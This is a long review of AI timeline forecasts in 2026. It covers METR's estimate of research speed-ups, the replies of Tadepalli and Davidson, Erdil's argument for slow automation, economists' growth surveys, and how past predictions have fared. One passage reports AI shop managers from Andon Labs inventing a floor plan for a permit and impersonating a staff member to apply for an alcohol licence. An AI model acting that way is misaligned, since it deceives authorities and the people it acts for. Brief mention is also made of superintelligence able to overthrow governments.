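Most of the simple methods don't include any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. But several of them use Anthropic's own data, and at least two use self-reports, so their agreement on late 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be.

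Lifland and colleagues got the February date by running the existing model, discarding the runs that didn't match METR's estimate, and taking the median of the rest. The runs they kept were unusual for the model, and they couldn't confidently explain why the model had gone wrong. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

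Keeping only matching runs also treats a rough estimate as a fact. Suppose someone trusts the model and gives a 4% chance that AI's true effect is this large, and that a study like METR's would report such an effect 50% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if the true effect were smaller. The study's result should then raise the chance that the effect is real from 4% to about 17%, whereas keeping only matching runs raises it to 100%. Nobody has to trust the model that much, and Lifland and colleagues had other reasons to change their minds. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, and a speed-up of that size would call for a much smaller change in the forecast.

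Other forecasts moved in the same direction:

- Cotra calculates that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. She calls this a naive extrapolation.
- Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that he puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.
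- The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away at least. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because he thinks automated research will fit so much progress into one year.

Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence of this kind arrives within the year. This is a much more moderate claim than a median of 2027, but he still thinks that companies should pause.

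### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that he and others had changed their views too quickly. His most important objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend.

Tadepalli thinks that is extremely unlikely. More productive researchers can each make good use of more chips, so a sensible company would give them more. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes software improve about 37% faster (2^0.45) and speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, with no help from AI. In Cotra's simpler model, the same doubling would halve the speed-up that researchers need in the second step, from as much as 9 times to 4.5 times.

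In his follow-up, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once he accounts for Anthropic's extra experimental compute. But he infers that extra compute from the company's incentives and has no figures for the amount. And if Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was arguably still the underlying cause.

For a forecast, whether a speed-up can be repeated matters more than who gets credit for it. A company can move chips from other uses to research, but it can't keep doing so for long, and buying more takes time and money. Any part of the speed-up that came from extra chips is therefore poor evidence for an intelligence explosion that would happen without them.

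Tadepalli also finds the self-reported speed-ups implausible. If AI really made researchers seven times as fast, the figure he used in his explainer, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of them or losing 91% of its experimental compute to giving up its best models. He doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree. The 98% follows if output grows with the square root of headcount, because matching a sevenfold speed-up would then take 49 times as many people. He also suspects that the question's wording inflates the answers, because someone who happily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

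OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and by Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply that the latest AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The estimates now vary by almost a factor of ten.

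| Evidence | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times |
| Cotra's calculation from METR's result | about 10 times |
| Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code | more than 2 times |
| OpenAI's survey, as Tadepalli reads it | about 1.3 times, compared with using GPT-5.2 |

The OpenAI survey's question is better than the polls' because respondents have to weigh AI against something else they value. But the survey measures the gain over GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that was already useful, so the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. It also covers a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only a little higher than the survey implies.

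His other evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up. Six months earlier, its best public model was far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its Gemini 4 models now do very well on benchmarks. If better internal AI were decisive, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. This is suggestive, but companies can also catch up by copying ideas or spending more, and he grants that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

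### Is the feedback strong enough?

Both sides could be right about parts of the loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides it into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to believe, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a surprisingly large increase in labour. He changes his mind only slightly about the second stage, where chips matter. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and the result doesn't show what would happen if the most important new algorithms emerged only in larger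 training runs.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident in this finding. Davidson counts the finding as a small point against the worry about larger training runs, but he still considers it very plausible that a shortage of chips for experiments will hold research back.

In this framework, if AI provided little extra labour and progress still doubled, then progress must have been easier to make than people thought, so scepticism about AI's contribution strengthens the third stage. Tadepalli can avoid this conclusion because Davidson makes an exception for cases where hiring or experimental compute also sped up significantly. Anthropic's experimental compute is therefore one of the most useful numbers it could publish.

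Davidson concludes that r in the growth model could be above or below 1, but that the evidence favours a value above 1, which would mean accelerating progress. METR's result can't show which is true, because people still do part of the research at Anthropic and the company's stock of chips is still growing. Even if r is below 1, Davidson expects fully automated research to make progress much faster than it is today.

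### From AI research to all mental work

A superhuman AI researcher would still need to produce general superintelligence, meaning AI that beats top experts in every field. The AI Futures Project's model treats this as another research milestone, so anything that brings automated research closer also speeds the arrival of general superintelligence. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this link. Training AI to run a business or treat patients may require data from businesses and hospitals, and even a superhuman AI researcher might have to wait for that data.

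METR studied progress towards automating AI research, so its report has no evidence on whether progress would stall before reaching other kinds of work. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

Kokotajlo answers that the need for so much data is itself a limitation of current AI. He expects fully automated research to remove this limitation fairly quickly and produce systems that learn from all sorts of experience as flexibly as people do. He could well be right if the problem lies in the algorithms, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

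In the November conversation, Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference and that a serious plan is needed even at the lower figure. They disagree much more about timing. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

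## The case for several decades

Erdil's median of 2040 is not the view of somebody who doubts that AI will matter. He expects AI to transform the economy eventually, but in April 2025 he explained why he thought this would take decades. His argument has three premises:

- No established trend points to full automation within a few years.
- Abilities that evolution perfected, such as common sense and carrying out a plan, are much harder to automate than they look.
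- Very fast progress needs more chips, more data from the real world and AI at work across the whole economy. AI researchers in a data centre can't produce it alone.

Matthew Barnett, then Erdil's colleague at Epoch AI, agreed with much of this but expected the economy to speed up about twenty years earlier than Erdil did. The table gives their medians from a 2025 debate and the figure from Erdil's April essay.

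| Milestone | Erdil | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all remote work | about 2045 (essay) or 2055 (debate) | – |
| GDP growth above 5% for a couple of years running | 2055–2060 | 2035–2040 |
| AI is capable enough to produce 30% growth | – | 2035–2040, perhaps earlier |
| GDP growth of 30% a year | – | about 2045 or slightly later |

Barnett's last two dates differ because he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce 30% growth. Even the more optimistic of the two thought economic growth might lag well behind AI's abilities.

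### Which trend should forecasters extend?

People who expect AGI soon often argue that AI has come so far in five years that there can't be much left to do. Erdil asks which trend they are extending. Labour's share of the US economy has barely moved, and extending that trend would put full automation a century or more away. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks written by experts, is a flawed guide to when AI will do whole jobs.

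Erdil considers revenue the most reliable trend, and Nvidia's the best example, because all the big buyers of AI chips contribute to it. He estimates how much revenue full automation of remote work would correspond to:

1. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and 46% of wages go to jobs that people can do from home. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The US economy is a quarter of the world's, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because remote jobs are less common in most other countries.
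3. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. That would have to grow 200-fold, or double 7.6 times, to reach $20 trillion.

At one doubling a year, this takes until about 2032. Erdil expects growth to slow before then, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, adjusted for inflation, at most twice in the following 25 years. In his preferred forecast for AI, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. The table shows how long 200-fold growth takes at different rates of slowdown, if the first doubling takes a year.

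| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time to grow 200-fold |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 11 years |
| 20% | 18 years |
| 30% | 33 years |
| 50% (the same number of dollars added each year) | 199 years |

Erdil's forecast of several decades depends on how severe the slowdown is. He says any slowdown would be enough, but in the table a 10% slowdown adds less than four years. One earlier boom isn't much evidence of how severe the slowdown would be.

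Barnett extends a different trend, in which AI mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the middle of the decade. He argues that if only three or four such domains are left, and AI masters them at the same pace, it will have mastered everything in 10 to 15 years. Erdil replies that those three successes took a billionfold increase in computing power. He estimates that developers could increase it perhaps another thousandfold by 2030, which would be enough for one more domain if each takes a similar increase, and he doubts that this domain would be the one that matters most for the economy. He also expects the list of domains to grow, because each success has revealed other abilities that AI lacks.

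Barnett reasonably objected to using revenue at all. An AI that can do most of a job may bring in little revenue until it can do the rest, so its economic impact could arrive suddenly. Erdil agreed that forecasters can't simply extrapolate from AI's past economic impact. This concession weakens his own calculation.

### What happened to revenue

The slowdown hasn't come so far. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a video recorded in July 2026, Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $47 billion a year by May. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown over six months at an annualised rate of 700%, or eightfold a year, and was on track to exceed a rate of $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. In April 2025, Erdil had put the revenue of the whole AI industry in the low tens of billions.

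Repeating Erdil's calculation with these companies' revenue gives a much earlier date. From $200 billion, revenue has to grow only 100-fold to reach $20 trillion. At the 2026 pace, the first doubling takes about four months. Even if growth then slows by 30% with each doubling, revenue reaches that level in about seven and a half years, in mid-2034. If the first doubling takes a year instead, revenue reaches it in 2049. Six months is a very short period to extrapolate from. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's revenue alone, on its recent trend, would equal world GDP in early 2028.

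Using AI companies' revenue also avoids an objection to Erdil's method. A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay pointed out that Nvidia's sales measure what companies spend on AI, not what they get out of it. Customers who pay OpenAI and Anthropic presumably find the product useful, and Wiblin estimates that Anthropic charges more than twice what its AI costs to run.

The evidence therefore counts strongly against Erdil's first premise but doesn't quite refute it, because internet revenue grew quickly for ten years before it slowed, and the current boom is less than four years old.

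### Moravec's paradox

Erdil's second premise starts from an observation associated with Hans Moravec, the roboticist who tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive from the brain's computing power. Much of what people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, is easy for machines, while much of what people do without thinking, such as recognising objects or walking across a cluttered room, is hard for them. The usual explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but did not select for skill at chess.

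Erdil draws from this the rule of thumb that an ability is probably hard to automate if nearly everyone has it to about the same degree. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computation and better software to get from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Human brains vary little in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests evolution never optimised them for chess. People differ far less in how well they handle a fork or a pencil. Barnett suggested assembling flat-pack furniture as a test of AI, because most people can do it and few are much better at it than others.

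Employers mostly pay for the ordinary abilities. Erdil counts agency among them, by which he means making a sensible plan, carrying it out and adapting it when something goes wrong. AI in early 2025 was very bad at this. Claude had been trained on many guides to the video game *Pokémon Red* and could tell a stuck player what to do, but when it played the game itself, it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. When something unexpected happened in a game, models often concluded that the game was broken.

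Erdil also described two puzzles set by Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models. In the first, one of 16 files contains a password, and if a file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but models opened files at random. In the second, the password is in one of ten files, opening a file costs $1, and finding the password earns $3. Finding it takes about five attempts on average, which costs more than the prize, so the best choice is not to play, but the models played anyway.

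Barnett expected developers to fix this whole class of failures within a few years. He pointed to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which models went from little better than guessing to beating the human experts within about a year. For agency, he suggested recording people doing their jobs, training a model on the recordings until it sometimes succeeds, and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Erdil thought this was the most promising route. He was more than 80% confident that about a trillion words of good data on making and following plans would be enough, but nobody had such data or knew what it would cost.

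Much of the disagreement was about transfer, meaning how much training on one kind of task improves a model's performance on others. If transfer is strong, a modest amount of workplace data could be enough, because the model has already learned so much about the world. If it is weak, developers have to collect data for one ability after another. Barnett was impressed by how well models handled conversations unlike any in their training data. Erdil was more struck that models with an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics had never, as far as he knew, proposed an interesting new definition.

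### Mathematics, cafés and video games

Moravec's paradox has predicted the order of events in 2026 quite well. In November, AI helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes this and several other major results from a ten-day period. Erdil admitted in the debate that he had underestimated progress in mathematics. But he also argued that automating mathematics alone would do little for economic growth because science has hundreds of other bottlenecks, and the proof doesn't count against that argument.

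Wiblin describes what happened when Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, put models in charge of real businesses. The AI manager of a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, made up a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated a member of Andon's staff to apply for an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The balance of a San Francisco shop under another AI manager fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new businesses run by people fail too, but these managers made mistakes that few people would.

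The same pattern appears in office work. On AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates a month of work in jobs such as product management, the best model met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks. These results are from before July, and models have improved since. Wiblin thinks AI was already getting better at messy work, but nobody has measured whether the gap between messy and well-defined tasks is shrinking.

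Erdil's prediction about cost has done worse. He noted that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research, and he expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on more practical tasks. Wiblin cites an analysis of METR's tasks by the AI safety group Redwood Research, which found that AI systems' cost stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge as they completed longer tasks. The analysis covers only well-defined software work, but it is the best measurement so far, and it shows no sign of AI's cost advantage disappearing.

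In the debate, Erdil said he would change his mind about agency if models became good at *Pokémon* games they had never read about, and that this would shift his forecast more than rising AI revenue had. In November 2026, according to Patel, he predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on the online store Steam in 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. So Erdil now expects rapid progress on abilities that he had used as evidence for long timelines. Playing a game and folding laundry are much narrower than running a café, and his second premise remains untested for entire jobs.

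### Why Erdil expects broad automation to come first

The third premise concerns how AI could speed up growth and its own development. Erdil and Barnett expected most of AI's value to come from huge numbers of systems doing ordinary work, and they thought engineers and factory supervisors contribute more useful innovation than people usually credit them with. They disagreed with the idea, popularised by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of a "country of geniuses in a data centre" that makes rapid scientific discoveries.

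Erdil illustrated the limits of brainpower with a remark attributed to the Duke of Wellington, that Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 extra soldiers. Ten Napoleons in one army would not have been worth 400,000, because an army that already has a brilliant commander needs other things more. Erdil thinks the same is true of research, where a shortage of experiments and data soon limits what more thinking can achieve. He also pointed out that Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently at about the same time, which suggests to him that discoveries depend heavily on the tools, observations and questions already available, and less on one exceptional mind.

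Barnett agreed with most of this. Their forecasts were twenty years apart because they disagreed about how many abilities AI still lacked and how well training would transfer, not because of the third premise. Erdil had also started out expecting a longer wait. Before he studied AI closely, he would have guessed that 30% growth was about 200 years away, whereas Barnett would have said the late 21st century.

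Erdil uses computing power as a second way to reach a date. He assumes that AI will initially need at least as much computation as the people it replaces:

1. Roughly eight billion people, with brains that each do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, do about 10²⁵ in total.
2. If chip prices keep falling at the usual rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years.
3. Spending $10 trillion a year at that price would buy 10²⁶ FLOP per second, ten times as much as all human brains.

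At the end of 2024, Nvidia's chips had only about as much computing power as four million human brains. Wiblin reports that the world's supply of AI computing power is tripling every year. At that rate, starting from the end of 2024, the supply would match all human brains in early 2032. Growth probably can't stay that fast for that long, since the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year.

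Erdil supported his assumption about efficiency by pointing out that in 2025 AI earned about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, close to the average person's economic output, and that this had not risen since ChatGPT came out. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase and thought the figure might fall by 2030. But in the first half of 2026, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold while computing power tripled. The rent for an H100, a chip released in 2022, had risen by about 50% since December. Revenue per chip has therefore almost certainly gone up, and this part of the argument has failed, at least for now.

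The main claim, that AI progress can't speed up enormously until AI has spread through the economy, is still untested, because no company has fully automated its research. In April 2025, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that algorithms would improve ten times as fast for several months in the next decade without much growth in chips. In November 2026, he gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only explosion in a three-year period. The two events are similar, so he seems to have become less confident in the main claim as well.

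### What economists expect

Economists have reached long timelines through different reasoning, and most expect far less growth than Erdil does. In the debate, he guessed AI would make the economy about 5% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. He contrasted this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's well-known estimate of about 0.5% over ten years, and criticised Acemoglu for assuming that AI in a decade would be only slightly better than today's.

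A newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids that problem by asking economists to imagine much more capable AI. It collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers paid the experts $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of invited experts finished it, though weighting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference to the main results.

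Participants considered three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, moderate progress 47%, and slow progress 39%. The table shows median forecasts of annual US growth for 2045–2049, with the typical 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

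| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

At 2.5% growth the economy doubles in about 28 years, and at 3.5% in about 20. Both growth rates are far below the 32% a year that would count as transformative on Cotra's definition. In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts attributed about half of that decline, or around ten million lost jobs, to AI.

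These forecasts are evidence for slow economic change, but not for slow progress in AI. The economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and they expected modest growth even if machines had already been able to do most jobs for fifteen years. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and shortages of infrastructure. By contrast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in earlier work cited by Karger and colleagues, gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

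Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement among experts about long-run growth came from differing views on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from differing views on the pace of AI progress. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of this disagreement unresolved.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage can take decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and jobs around them.

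The small measured effects of AI on the economy are consistent with this. Karger and colleagues review several studies of employment. One found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so AI may not have been the cause. A third study found little change in the overall mix of occupations. US economic growth was close to its usual rate, averaging 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025.

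GDP misses part of the benefit because many AI tools are free. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid. That was 54% more than a year earlier but still less than 1% of GDP.

Adoption can be fast even when the effects on GDP are slow. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected, largely because programmers and their employers began using AI agents within months of the agents becoming reliable. Coding is unusually easy to delegate, since a developer can try an agent on one task and run the code it writes. Hospitals and courts will probably take much longer to adopt AI, and most of the economy is more like them than like a software company.

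Adoption is fastest inside AI companies. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that, among its researchers, the heaviest 10% of coding-agent users went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. The slow-adoption argument may therefore be right about growth but of little use for predicting when AI will take over AI research.

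### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel had been one of the most prominent people arguing for longer timelines. Wiblin recalls that in late 2025 much of the industry had come to believe from Patel's interviews that AI couldn't do significant jobs without a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Patel's forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, was therefore a big change.

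The speed of progress in mathematics impressed him most. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They did this without being able to invent important new areas of mathematics, an inability Toby Ord considers a major limitation.

Patel thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand something better, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can measure both. He also thinks many advances combine existing ideas. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that somebody could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier from ideas then in circulation.

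Cindy Wu made the most direct challenge, replying that most of the work is choosing a measure that AI can't game and collecting the data behind it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that researchers already have some good general measures, such as how well a model predicts unfamiliar text or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also describes a study he helped fund, which found that better data contributed more than better model designs to progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, between 2019 and 2026. Most of the gains in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

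This is a reasonable reply about pre-training, but it doesn't show that AI researchers can generate the data Erdil thinks agency requires, such as records of people carrying out long plans in real workplaces.

Patel still accepts most of Erdil's second premise. He says current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He disagrees with the third premise. Erdil expects AI to automate much of the economy before progress speeds up dramatically. Patel expects AI to automate AI research first, make as much progress in a single year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and gain the missing abilities that way.

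Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, but less far. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because of results on very large, easily checked software tasks. Wiblin moved his AGI forecast about a year earlier but thinks a slow transition lasting until the mid-2030s is still quite possible. One of his reasons is that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on easily checked tasks improves performance on everything else. Erdil and Barnett were arguing about the same question in 2025.

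### Erdil's changing forecast

In the debate, Barnett asked Erdil whether he had ever moved his forecast later. If new evidence always makes AI seem closer, a forecaster should anticipate this and move the forecast even earlier now. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias.

He has changed it again since. In November 2023 he expected AI to be able to do any remote job in about 40 years, or around 2063. His two estimates in 2025 were 2055 and 2045, and his November 2026 median for full automation is 2040. If "full automation" includes physical work, the latest change is larger than five years. Three changes in the same direction could still be chance, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

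Other forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks well-known forecasters and finds that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, with Besiroglu among the exceptions. Several then moved them later during 2025, but everyone in the sample who published a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

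## How past predictions have turned out

In 2026, some forecasters moved their dates earlier to correct for having been too cautious. Earlier generations had been too optimistic. In the 1960s, two founders of AI expected machines to match people well before the end of the century, and in the 2010s several companies promised driverless cars that arrived years late or not at all.

### Simon's and Minsky's forecasts

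Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted in a 1957 lecture that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. It is harder to say when the prediction about the theorem came true. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996, but under a strict definition of "important" the prediction could be considered unmet until 2026.

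Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and Minsky's in about 1997, if a generation is thirty years.

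Both men had watched programs master things that people find hard, such as proofs in logic, and assumed that programs would master other human abilities at a similar pace. They also couldn't know how much computation this would take. The computers of 1965 were far too slow to train anything like a modern model.

Famous quotations give a slightly misleading picture of the period because people remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, many thought human-level AI would take fifty years or longer.

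### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the first systematic study of this record in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year so they could compare them. They used the middle of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median for a group of experts. They didn't adjust the dates of predictions that covered only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, since there were few of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

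Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. Experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, and people within each group disagreed widely. Predictions whose dates had already passed also looked just like those whose dates had not. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do poorly, because people develop good judgement mainly when they get quick, clear feedback, which they can't get on a twenty-year forecast.

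Twenty years is a convenient distance for a public prediction because it is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will check. The collection also favours short forecasts, since somebody who thinks AI is two centuries off has little reason to write about it. The cluster around twenty years is therefore better evidence about who publishes predictions than about what the whole field believed. The newer predictions could still be right despite resembling the failed ones, because a correct prediction made twenty years before AI arrived would take the same form.

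### Is AI always the same distance away?

Surveys are a fairer test of this claim, because the people running them choose whom to ask. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their survey, sent out in 2012 and 2013, asked about a less demanding milestone than later surveys did. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, lists the medians from several other surveys, including those by Gruetzemacher and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. She also gives the results of a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters predicted when a weaker milestone, "advanced AI", would arrive. The table adds AI Impacts' later surveys.

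| Year | Group | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040–2050 | about 27–38 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 2061 | 45 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2068 | 50 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 2060 | 38 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters ("advanced AI") | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2047 | 24 |

The claim that AI is always the same distance away describes the predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected fairly well, but it is wrong about surveys of researchers in the last ten years. If it were right, the median predicted date would get a year later every year. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in 2023, so the expected wait almost halved over the whole period.

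A related claim is that forecasters put AI just within their own lifetimes, perhaps because they hope it will save them from dying. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law. To test it, Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster could expect to die. If the law held, most predictions would fall shortly before that year, and younger people would give later dates than older ones. They found no such pattern. The surveys don't fit the law either, since the researchers who gave 2116 for the automation of every occupation can't have expected to live to see it.

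### Predicting scores on AI tests

Nobody can check forecasts of human-level AI yet, but forecasts of AI test scores are easy to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. One test, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to professional level. The table shows the first year's results.

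| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The MATH miss was so large partly by luck, because the winning score came out on the day the contest closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, which would have made the forecasters look too optimistic. But they had expected AI to pass 50% only in 2025, so they were still about three years off. AI fell short of the forecast on only one test, which measures reliability under attack and is closer to what alignment researchers care about than the other three.

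Forecasters did better after this surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his own published forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. Two questions are a small sample, but they suggest that people can forecast test scores reasonably well one year ahead if they have just seen how fast scores can rise.

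The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and its questions covered longer periods. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
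| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A forecaster who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have got all four questions wrong for that one reason. The four misses, all in the same direction, are therefore weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent mistakes would be.

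The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. So these forecasters underestimated AI software but not technology in general, since they overestimated projects that required building expensive plants.

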